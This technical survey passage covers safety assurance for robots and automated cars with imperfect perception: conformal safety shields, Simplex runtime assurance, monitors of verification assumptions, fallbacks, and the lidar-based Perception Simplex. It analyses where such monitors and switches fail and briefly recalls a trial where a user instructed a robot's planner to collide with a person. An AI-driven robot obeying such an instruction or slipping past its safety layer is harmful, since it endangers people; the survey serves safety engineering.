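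### Conformal prediction and shields

These methods need either an error limit ε or a set from a trained network, and it isn't obvious how far to trust either. *Conformal prediction* is a calibration method that turns each point estimate into a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability, if new data resemble the calibration data.

In a common version for a classifier, engineers take labelled images that they did not use for training and score each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct answer. With 99 images and a target of 95%, they use the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set misses the correct answer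 at most 5% of the time. This holds however bad the network is, but a worse network produces larger sets.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a *shield*, a checker that restricts a robot at each step to actions computed to be safe. The shield is first built for perfect perception. For each state and action, the PRISM model checker computes the probability of failure within five steps if the robot takes this action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ. At run time, the robot gets a set of possible states from its camera image and may take only actions permitted in all of them.

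The example is again the taxiing aircraft with five positions and three headings. A small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for the aircraft and supplied 5,500 images. In the published model, an aircraft far to the left and pointing left must turn right, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left exceeds the heading limit. An aircraft far to the right and pointing right must turn left. If the set contains both states, no action is permitted in both, and the aircraft is *stuck*.

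Scarbro and colleagues compared this shield with one that takes the network's single best estimate as the truth. They tried coverage targets of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally made failure less likely. At 95% coverage, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At the higher targets, the sets were so large that the aircraft was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs. Much of the reduction in failures at these targets came from runs that ended early.

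Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on what the robot does next. It can take another image, stop, alert a person or switch to a backup controller, a choice Scarbro and colleagues do not study. A ground robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Better perception would not entirely remove the problem. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system with perfect perception in which a permitted action almost certainly leads to a stuck state, because the shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

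### When the robot visits different states

Like a conformance rate, coverage is an average over the sampled states. Suppose the sets contain the true value for 99% of images taken at the centre of a taxiway and 80% of images taken at its edge, where mistakes are most dangerous. If four-fifths of the calibration images come from the centre and the rest from the edge, average coverage is 95.2%. For an aircraft that spends half its time at the edge, it is only 89.5%.

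A shield makes such a mismatch likely because it changes what the robot does and therefore which states it visits. Scarbro and colleagues state in their abstract that the shield results in local safety, meaning that, with high probability, each permitted action leaves a safe way to continue. In the body of the paper, they explain that this guarantee would follow if the calibration data came from the shielded robot, but that in practice the data come from an unshielded robot choosing actions at random or, for the taxiing images, from a robot placed at random positions. They suggest repeatedly running the shielded robot, collecting new images and recalibrating, but leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee. The reduction in failures is therefore an experimental result, and the local guarantee remains unproved.

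Scarbro and Mangal, two of the same researchers, address the mismatch in a later paper, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a system whose true state the controller cannot see. Scarbro and Mangal use the rates in a confusion matrix, which has a separate row for each true state. These rates don't change when the robot spends more time at the edge. Like Peper and colleagues, they use an interval for each rate.

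The shield also takes account of earlier observations, by keeping a range for the probability of each state. In one of their examples, a robot has a 40% to 60% probability of being in state 1, and otherwise it is in state 2. Perception then gives an output that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The lowest new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

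and the highest, by the same calculation with the other limits, is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 blocks it, because the true probability might be only 0.54. Provided the real error rates lie within the intervals, every action that the shield permits would also be permitted under perfect perception with at least the required probability.

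This method handles changes in where the robot goes, but only partly handles changes in how perception behaves. Scarbro and Mangal argue that the intervals give some protection against changes in perception. But the intervals reflect sample size, so they narrow as more data is collected. With 2,000 errors in 100,000 clear-weather images, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.9% to 2.1%, and the error rate in fog could be far outside it. The method also takes a lot of computation. In tests on four simulated systems, the version with the guarantee did not scale to the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

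### From one observation to a whole run

Even if every step is fairly safe, a long run may not be. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit for their shield under perfect perception. If the robot starts in a state with a permitted action and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.01 and n = 100, this upper limit is 63%. With the strictest setting in the taxiing study, λ = 0.1, it is 96% after 30 steps. A particular robot may do much better, but the formula cannot be improved in general, because a robot whose only permitted action fails with probability λ at every step reaches the limit exactly. The risk accumulates because the shield checks only that a safe way to continue exists and does not make the robot take it. To keep the limit below 1% over 100 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0001.

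That theorem assumes perfect perception, and Scarbro and colleagues leave a similar result for the conformal shield to future work. Such a result would also have to account for how often the sets miss the true state. Suppose each set contains the true state with 99% probability and a run has 100 observations. At least one set misses in 63% of runs if the misses are independent, but in only 1% of runs if they persist for whole runs, as errors caused by low sun may.

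If designers assume nothing about how misses cluster, they can only bound the chance of a miss during a run by adding up the chances for each observation. To guarantee that at most 1% of runs contain a miss, they need a miss rate of at most 0.01% per observation. With fewer than 9,999 calibration images, conformal prediction can only guarantee that rate by returning every possible state, and the taxiing study had 825. A miss may be harmless if the actions permitted for the wrong states are also safe in the true one, but a run can also fail without any misses because the shield accepts a risk of up to λ at each step.

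Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrate on whole rooms instead of single images, which avoids adding up risks. Their robot walks through rooms full of chairs, using a network that draws a box around each object it detects. Each calibration room's score is the smallest enlargement with which the boxes together cover all the chairs from every viewpoint. Conformal prediction then uses these scores to find an enlargement that is sufficient for a chosen share of new rooms.

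If the enlargement is sufficient in a room, it is sufficient from every viewpoint there, so the guarantee does not depend on the robot's route or the length of the run. The guarantee also accounts for missed objects, because a room counts as a failure if the network detects none of the chairs from some viewpoint and so leaves no box to enlarge. Since the guarantee covers every viewpoint, the robot can combine views, treating a place as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from every view so far include it. This reduces the space that the large boxes block as the robot walks.

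Dixit and colleagues tested their method in 100 new simulated rooms. The share of rooms in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space stayed below the chosen limit at every setting, but it exceeded the limit at every setting when they calibrated on the average over viewpoints instead of the worst one. They also tested the method on a real four-legged robot with 30 arrangements of chairs.

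The proof covers only stationary obstacles, and it considers every viewpoint, whereas the researchers calibrated on a fixed sample of viewpoints. A strong guarantee for new rooms also requires calibrating on many rooms. With 400 rooms, the researchers' example, and 99% confidence in the calibration, the method can guarantee safety in at most about 98.9% of new rooms. The remaining risk is per room rather than per day, so a robot that works every day in one of the exceptions may make the same dangerous mistake every time it passes the same chair.

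## What does a Simplex design guarantee when the state estimate is wrong?

A robot that refuses an action needs an alternative. In the taxiing study, a shielded aircraft with no permitted action was stuck. *Runtime assurance* avoids this by adding a verified monitor and a verified fallback to an unverified component. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which switches from an unverified controller to a verified one while the verified one can still keep the system safe.

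### Two controllers and a switch

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented Simplex in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* as a way to introduce new control software while a machine keeps running. They demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. The plant benefits from the new controller, and a decision module switches to a trusted controller if the new one has a fault.

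Lui Sha generalized the idea in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He explains it with a sorting problem in a later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list's items but not change them, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct no matter how faulty the fast program is.

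Commands to a physical system are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha requires only that the command lead to a state that the simple controller can handle. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could take over.

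In the sorting example, the list is in the computer's memory, so the check examines the actual items. A robot's decision module has to examine an estimate instead, because the robot's surroundings are outside the computer.

### The switching rule and its proof

The decision module must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a safety violation. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switching rule therefore uses the *recoverable region* R, a smaller set within the states that meet the safety requirement. If the backup takes over in R, it keeps the system in R.

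Suppose the decision module chooses a controller every T seconds. Let Reach(x) be the set of all states the system could pass through in the next T seconds, starting from x, with the unverified controller in charge. The rule is that the unverified controller may act only if

Reach(x) ⊆ R.

The rule lets the unverified controller act only if every state up to the next decision will be in R. Otherwise the backup acts, which also keeps the system in R. So if the system is in R at one decision, it stays in R until the next. Since it starts in R, it follows by induction that the system never leaves R and never violates the safety requirement.

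This proof assumes nothing about the unverified controller except the physical limits on its commands, which determine Reach(x), so engineers can replace a neural network with a newer one, or with a language model, without redoing the proof. A common variant predicts only where the controller's proposed command leads. It rejects fewer commands because it doesn't have to allow for the worst one.

The proof assumes that x is the true state throughout. The system must actually start in R, and the decision module must compute Reach(x) from the true x. If the backup reacts to its surroundings, it must react to the actual surroundings.

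### An estimate in place of the state

For the braking robot, the backup is full braking, and R contains the states in which the person is at least one stopping distance away. At 1.5 m/s the rule gives the familiar threshold of 1.05 m, or 1.45 m if perception may overstate distances by 0.4 m. In general, the decision module replaces x by the set M⁻¹(x̂) of true states compatible with the estimate x̂, and lets the unverified controller act only if

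Reach(x) ⊆ R for every x in M⁻¹(x̂).

The same induction then works if the backup also preserves R when acting on any estimate the perception contract allows. Full braking meets this condition because it ignores the estimate.

An error in the speed estimate can also cause a collision. Suppose the decision module adjusts its threshold to the measured speed. The wheel sensors report 1.2 m/s when the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s. The module calculates that the robot needs 0.24 m until the next check and 0.48 m to stop, a total of 0.72 m. With a person 0.80 m away, it lets the robot continue. At the next check 0.50 m remains, and the robot needs 0.75 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the person at about 0.87 m/s. Switching earlier also prevents this, if the engineers know that the speed reading can be up to 0.3 m/s too low.

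Switching to the backup earlier does not help if the detector misses a person. Suppose the person is 0.90 m away. If the robot brakes now, it stops with 0.15 m to spare, so the backup is adequate. But the perceived state contains no obstacle, so the decision module does not switch. Even if the detector misses the person only at this check and finds them at the next, 0.2 seconds later, the distance is down to 0.60 m and the robot hits them at about 0.67 m/s despite braking.

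A more capable backup can increase the danger. A backup that steers around obstacles normally uses the same map as the decision module, so it may swerve to avoid a box the detector found and hit a person the detector missed. The missed detection then causes both the decision module and the backup to fail, even though both work as their designers verified.

Simplex was not designed to handle wrong state estimates. Sha's conditions are that the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults the engineers have allowed for. A simple component can meet the first two conditions and still receive a wrong estimate. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, describes a similar gap for physical failures, which can change how a machine responds so that the original backup no longer works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled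 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless proposes Simplex for systems built on large pretrained models. Its design switches to the safe controller when the "monitored state" indicates that the safety conditions are at risk, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that state.

### What the newer designs assume about the state

Verifying a backup controller in advance can be difficult. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) presents black-box Simplex, a design in which both the main controller and the backup may be unverified. At each step, the main controller proposes a command and the backup proposes a plan to follow after it. The decision module simulates the command and then the plan from the current state. If the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the module permits the command and stores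 the plan. Otherwise, it follows the plan it stored earlier. Since it stores only plans that pass the check, it always has a safe one available. When a new command and plan pass, the main controller can take over again.

This shifts verification work from the design stage to runtime, but the simulation still starts from the current state. To allow for uncertainty, Hobbs and colleagues suggest simulating a set containing every state the system might reach, instead of a single path. If perception error has a known bound, the simulation can start from every possible true state within that bound of the estimate.

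A stored plan also helps when perception fails suddenly. If the camera stops working, the robot can follow the last plan without new images, as long as the plan's starting estimate was within bounds and nothing has since moved into the robot's path. Short plans are much safer to follow this way. If the estimated heading is wrong by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the robot ends up 4 cm to one side of where it should be after braking over 0.75 m, but 75 cm to one side after driving 15 m to a parking place. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as backup trajectories get longer.

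Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control forever after a switch. Their neural Simplex design hands control back to the neural controller and retrains it to make fewer unsafe choices. They applied it to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas, among other systems.

The decision to hand control back also depends on the perceived state. If a robot has braked so close to a person that its lidar no longer detects them, a decision module that hands control back as soon as the state looks safe would let the robot drive on. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design *unlatched*. A *latched* design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds, for example until a human operator has assessed the problem. Latching is the better choice wherever perception may stop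 detecting the obstacle that caused the switch. Retraining doesn't help with missed obstacles, because an obstacle that doesn't trigger a switch gives the neural controller nothing to learn from.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combines neural Simplex with a new way to derive the switching condition. In tests on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, the system switched only a short time before a violation became unavoidable. It stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. The Simplex proof covers that attack because it requires no assumptions about the neural controller, but it would not cover the same attack on the decision module's inputs. Switching late lets the better-performing neural controller run longer when the state is known exactly, but it leaves little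 room for error when the state is estimated.

A robot contains many components that nobody can verify, so *SOTER* (Desai and Ghosh, 2018) applies the Simplex idea to one component at a time. SOTER is a programming framework in which each protected module consists of an uncertified controller, a certified controller and a safety specification. A well-formed module always satisfies its specification, and programmers build the robot's software by composing such modules. Its case study is a surveillance drone. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) later brought the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used software platform, and tested it on several simulated robots with multiple protected modules.

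Composition protects against independent faults in the components, but not against a wrong state estimate that the modules share. If a motion planner and a motor controller both check their commands against the same map, neither check accounts for a person missing from that map. Adding a third module that uses the map would not reduce the risk.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

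The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is a runtime assurance system with a record in service. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

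In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the unverified controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the manoeuvre if the path meets the terrain, with a buffer added. The perceived state comes from navigation instruments and the map, and the published requirements include terrain data that is accurate and detailed enough for safe operation. This is an assumption about perception, and a mast missing from the map would violate it, just as an undetected person would violate a robot's. It is easier to meet than the assumption a robot needs, because terrain doesn't move.

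Auto GCAS also monitors the subsystems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed, because a wrong estimate from a faulty navigation unit might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback with a conscious pilot on board, but it would not be for a robot whose main controller is untrusted.

The size of the buffer is limited because pilots may turn the system off, and lose its protection, if it intervenes too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers concluded that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 300 m in that time, and all the errors in its position and the terrain data have to fit within that distance. One pilot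 said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

### Monitoring the assumption itself

Auto GCAS can test its instruments for known faults. A neural network's errors can break the assumptions of a safety proof even when every device works, so engineers also need a warning when this happens. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues build such a warning in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). They first prove a system safe under explicit assumptions. They then monitor each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine these estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. A robot could switch to its backup when this confidence gets too low.

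The main test system is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it. The proof needs two assumptions, and each has its own monitor. The first is that the vehicle's position and heading are in a region where verification succeeded. Its monitor tracks many possible positions and headings, weights them by how well they fit the sensor readings, and reports the share of the weight inside the region. The second is that the vehicle and its sensors behave as modelled, including a limit on the heading error. Its monitor checks whether any values within the assumed limits could have produced the last four readings.

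Suppose the monitors report confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 that their assumptions hold. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product, 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues also try a weighted average, which gives 0.85 with equal weights, and the square of the product, a deliberately cautious choice that gives 0.52. The average is a poor choice for safety because a high value from one monitor can mask a low value from the other. If the monitors report 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.50 but the product is below 0.05. They also try logistic regression and a Bayesian update, which learn how to combine the values from data in which both monitors ran together.

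The independence assumption matters most for redundant sensors, where safety requires only that at least one of them works. With the same two confidences, 0.9 and 0.8, assuming independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If fog disables both sensors at once, the true probability may be only 0.90, which makes failure five times as likely as calculated. When both assumptions have to hold, the true probability is between 0.70 and 0.80 whatever the dependence between them, so the product of 0.72 is off by at most 0.08.

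Ruchkin and colleagues measured how well each confidence separated safe from unsafe situations. A score of 1 means every safe moment got a higher confidence than every unsafe one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The second system in the results is the "mountain car", a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill in a limited number of steps.

| Confidence based on | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
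|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian update | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Combining the monitors helped, although for the underwater vehicle the product was hardly better than the first monitor alone. A score of 0.82 means that when a safe moment is paired with an unsafe one, the unsafe one gets the higher confidence in about one of every five or six pairs. The assumptions were well chosen, since when they failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car reached the top in time in only 18% of cases.

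A false alarm causes an unnecessary stop, but after a missed alarm the controller keeps running outside the conditions assumed in its proof. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore measure overconfidence separately, as the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeds the actual success rate. For the underwater vehicle, the product overstated safety by up to 18 percentage points. When they penalised overconfidence more heavily during calibration, this error disappeared. The same change hardly helped with the mountain car. Even the squared product still overstated the chance of success by about 17 percentage points when it reported a confidence of 90% or more, a level at which a decision module would not switch controllers.

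Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and the backup reliably prevents it. The robot should then switch to the backup whenever the probability of safety falls below 99%. To apply this threshold, it would need such a monitor's confidences to be accurate to about one percentage point near 99%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using their monitors for early warning rather than for the final decision about safety, and their results support this.

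The tests also leave out the hardest perception errors. The sensor readings came from simple formulas with a few noise parameters, not from a camera or object detector. This kind of monitor looks for readings that conflict with the model or with each other. It could flag a person who appears in one image and vanishes in the next, but not a person the detector misses in every image, because the detector's output would be the same as for an empty corridor.

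### Choosing the fallback

If a robot switches to its fallback because its perception looks unreliable, the fallback has to work without that perception and bring the robot to a state where it can remain. Hobbs and colleagues give two common choices: ground vehicles and hovering aircraft stop in a safe place, while fixed-wing aircraft fly a safe circle.

A car can brake in a straight line with almost no perception, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway endangers its occupants and the traffic behind. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer if the car can detect where the shoulder is and whether it is clear, which may not be possible after a camera fails. A sensible design would have the car pull over when lane detection still works and brake in its lane only when it doesn't.

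An aeroplane in flight cannot stop to stay safe. If the camera fails during a landing approach, the aeroplane can climb away and circle. To do this, it needs to know its altitude, attitude and position and have clear airspace, but it does not need to see the runway. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs low. The aeroplane then has to land, so it needs either another way to find the runway or a pilot who can see it.

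Cutting power to an arm that is holding a load may be the worst option, because the arm may sag or the gripper may open and drop the load on somebody. Holding still is usually better, but not if the load is pressing on a person, and lowering the load requires knowing what is underneath it. If two robots are carrying the same object, one that suddenly stops or moves may damage the other. For such cases, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that blocks recovery manoeuvres while robots are physically connected. Holding still can also fail if the weight estimate is wrong, since an arm that calculates its holding force for 5 kg will not hold 10 kg. The arm doesn't need that estimate if its joint brakes and gripper stay locked without power and can hold the heaviest load it can lift.

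## Can the safety layer have perception of its own that is verifiable?

A Simplex design cannot prevent a collision with a person its detector has missed, because the decision module relies on the same map as the controller it supervises. Engineers could give the decision module its own perception, but if that were a second neural network, nobody could prove that it detects the person either. Ayoosh Bansal, Lui Sha (who pioneered Simplex) and their collaborators instead reduced the perception task until a classical algorithm simple enough to analyse could do it. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is in its path and how far away it is, but not what it is.

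In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out which obstacles a particular lidar algorithm is certain to detect. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), the same team built a safety layer for cars around that algorithm. The *mission layer* is the car's full driving software, including its neural networks. The *safety layer* runs the lidar algorithm and compares the obstacles it finds with those the mission layer detected. If the mission layer missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes the car to a stop.

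### Why existence is enough

Bansal and colleagues chose to focus on missed obstacles after surveying fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three of the four crashes they found with public investigation reports, the software failed to detect what was in the car's path: a truck in 2016, a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a road barrier) in 2018 and a white semi-trailer in 2019. In the fourth, also in 2018, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. Four crashes are too few to show how common such failures are, and Bansal and colleagues note that the software's response was not necessarily the cause. But the pedestrian's case is a good reason not to make detection depend on classification.

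The formal argument for dropping classification is short. Let O₁, …, O_M be the areas that the obstacles occupy. A car at position x avoids a collision if it is outside every one of these areas, which is the same as being outside their union:

x ∉ O₁ and … and x ∉ O_M ⟺ x ∉ O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M.

The right-hand side requires a map of occupied ground, without labels or even boundaries between objects.

This is correct at any given moment, but obstacles move, and predicting where one will be usually depends on knowing whether it is, for example, a pillar or a child who may run. Perception Simplex instead computes everywhere an obstacle could reach before the car stops, given the obstacle's measured position and velocity and a limit on its acceleration. Without a classification, that limit has to suit the most agile obstacle the car might meet, so the car will sometimes brake for a pillar as if it could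 move into the road.

Like the braking robot's contract, the remaining requirements limit only overestimates of distance. Bansal and colleagues set the limit at 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance, or d̂ ≤ 1.05d + 0.1. Detections must also cover at least 75% of a line that represents the obstacle's nearest side. The safety layer may miss an obstacle that is completely hidden behind another one, because the car would have to hit the nearer one first.

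### How the algorithm finds an obstacle

The algorithm, called *depth clustering*, uses a rotating lidar with a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the lasers produce a column of points, the lowest of which is on the ground near the car. The algorithm works up the column and calculates the slope between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is 0 degrees, and on the back of a lorry it is 90. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, 10 degrees in the tests, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it in the column as obstacles.

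Suppose the lidar is 2 m above a flat road, and three neighbouring beams would reach the ground at 30, 33 and 37 m. A box stands 31 m away. The first beam hits the ground 1 m in front of the box. At the box, the second beam is 12 cm above the ground and the third is 32 cm.

If the box is 40 cm tall, both of these beams hit it. The slope is 7 degrees from the ground point to the first point on the box, and 90 degrees between the two points on the box, so the algorithm detects it. If the box is 20 cm tall, the third beam passes over it. The 7-degree slope to the single point on the box is below the threshold, so the algorithm classifies the box as road.

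Whenever two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope changes from 0 degrees to some intermediate angle and then to 90. One of these changes must be at least 45 degrees, so the algorithm detects the obstacle with any threshold below 45. This is most of the proof of Theorem 1 in both papers. The rest shows that a single beam is enough if the slope from the last ground point exceeds the threshold.

Beams spread out with distance, so the smallest height that the algorithm is certain to detect rises with distance in jagged steps. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above the steps, which gives the *detectability model*

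y ≥ ax + b.

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the lidar on Waymo's self-driving cars, the exact limit stayed below 0.5 m in every plotted case, out to 75 m, including leaning surfaces and obstacles with a gap underneath. The analysis also covers sloping roads and noisy distance readings, but the plotted limits don't account for them. For a lidar accurate to 2 cm, noise probably has little effect on the limits, but the effect of a steep ramp is harder to guess.

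The model holds under three constraints:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a reading. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough that it cannot fit between two neighbouring directions of the rotating lidar. With the Waymo lidar, a post 10 cm wide meets this condition up to 42 m away. With the coarser lidar in the team's simulations, it does so only up to about 6 m.
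- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of Waymo's main lidar reaches the ground 6.7 m away, so other sensors have to cover anything nearer.

### From detection range to a speed limit

If the car can rely on detecting an obstacle only within a certain distance, it must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. Theorem 4 of *Perception Simplex* makes this exact. It assumes that a regulation sets the minimum height of obstacles that cars have to detect. The detectability model then gives the range at which detection is certain, and subtracting a safety margin leaves a stopping distance D. During the computer's delay L, a car at speed v travels vL, and it then needs v²/2a to brake at deceleration a. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

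v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulations, the obstacle is a saloon car whose rear is 0.75 m high. For a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and a margin of 0.1 m, Bansal and colleagues give a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, about 64 km/h. By our calculation, the approaching car travels 0.18 m during the delay and 20.91 m while braking from that speed. With the margin added, the safety layer must be guaranteed to detect the saloon from 21.2 m away, far less than the lidar's nominal range of 100 m.

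The delay of 0.01 s is optimistic. In the team's own measurements, obstacle detection took up to 38 milliseconds and the code that responds to faults up to 10. These figures exclude time spent waiting for data, and a lidar that turns ten times a second can add another 0.1 s. The formula shows how much each assumption matters:

| Change to the published parameters | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 m/s |
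| Delay of 0.048 s, the measured worst cases | 17.4 m/s |
| Delay of 0.148 s, with a wait for the next scan | 16.7 m/s |
| Half the braking force | 12.5 m/s |
| Haze that cuts the lidar's range to 10 m | 12.1 m/s |

The last row uses the team's rule of thumb that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In dense fog the simulated lidar would have a range of 1 m, for which the formula still gives a speed limit of 3.6 m/s. But the lidar is 2.3 m above the road, so none of its beams would reach the ground, and the third constraint would fail. The speed limit also depends on the car's estimate of its lidar's current range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

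The proof is simple. Any stationary obstacle of the required height is in the safety layer's list by the time the car is within detection range. If the mission layer has missed it and the car might hit it, the safety layer brakes, and a car below the speed limit stops in time. The first claim is the weakest because the geometric analysis covers only the separation of obstacles from ground. The full algorithm then groups the points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms, which could discard a real obstacle. Bansal and colleagues list analyzing these later steps as future work, so for now Theorem 4 has to assume that they discard no real obstacles.

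### Tests on recordings and in simulation

To test whether the complete algorithm misses obstacles, Bansal and colleagues ran it on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contain 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted once per frame. Of these, 93,030 were beyond the 6.7 m blind zone and 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They found that the label was too large or misplaced in 153 cases. The other ten were consecutive frames of a single vehicle, which the algorithm had split into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles.

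Their explanations are plausible, but the people who reclassified the 163 cases had also built the system. Because frames of the same vehicle are so alike, the 7,565 detections are weaker evidence against rare misses than the same number of independent detections would be. The test covered only clear weather, so it shows how the algorithm performs when its constraints hold, but not how often they fail.

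For the simulations, Bansal and colleagues combined the safety layer with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and deleted obstacles from Apollo's output. A stationary vehicle stood 10 to 100 m ahead, and the car started at between 5 and 40 m/s. They ran each combination of speed and distance ten times and compared the results with those of a car that braked fully from the start.

Below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as the car that braked at once. Some collisions were inevitable, because a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and the other vehicle was sometimes only 10 m away. Above the limit, Perception Simplex had more collisions than the car that braked at once. These results support the theorem but not the exact limit, since the only speeds tested below it were 5, 10 and 15 m/s, and at 15 m/s the car can stop with about 6 m to spare.

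The researchers did not measure false alarms on the Waymo recordings. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, brief false alarms caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed.

### What "deterministic" covers

The journal version, *Perception simplex* (2024), claims "deterministic fault tolerance against obstacle existence detection faults". "Deterministic" is fair in the sense that the theorem contains no probabilities. If all its conditions hold, the car stops in time. This is real progress on conformance because the conditions for depth clustering concern sizes, surfaces and weather, which engineers can measure, whereas nobody can list the conditions under which LaneNet conforms to its contract.

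However, some of the conditions can fail without any sign. If a robot faces a glass door, the lidar beams may pass through it and return from the wall behind, so the corridor appears open. A monitor for faulty sensors would not detect a fault, because each reading is the correct distance to a real surface.

Theorem 4 also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Of the four obstacles in the crash survey, only the crash attenuator is fixed to the road. The safety layer would brake for an undetected pedestrian who steps in front of the car, reducing the speed of the impact, but it cannot guarantee that the car stops in time.

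The safety layer is also limited to responding to obstacles the mission layer has missed. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until the mission layer detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit it. They defend this because hitting the deer may be better than causing a collision with other vehicles, and the safety layer cannot determine which is better.

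That design may be sensible on a motorway, but it would be wrong for a robot whose planner might follow a malicious user's instructions. In the RoboGuard trial where the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them, the danger began after the robot had correctly perceived the person. The safety layer of such a robot should brake for every obstacle in the robot's path, whether or not the planner has detected it. This needs only a small change to the published logic, though it would cause more unnecessary stops.

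### Estimating the brakes during operation

The speed limit depends heavily on deceleration, so assuming the worst case makes the vehicle slow. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for an air taxi that descends vertically with a lidar underneath. As a fallback, the taxi halts and hovers until the obstacle moves, the mission layer detects it, or a person takes over.

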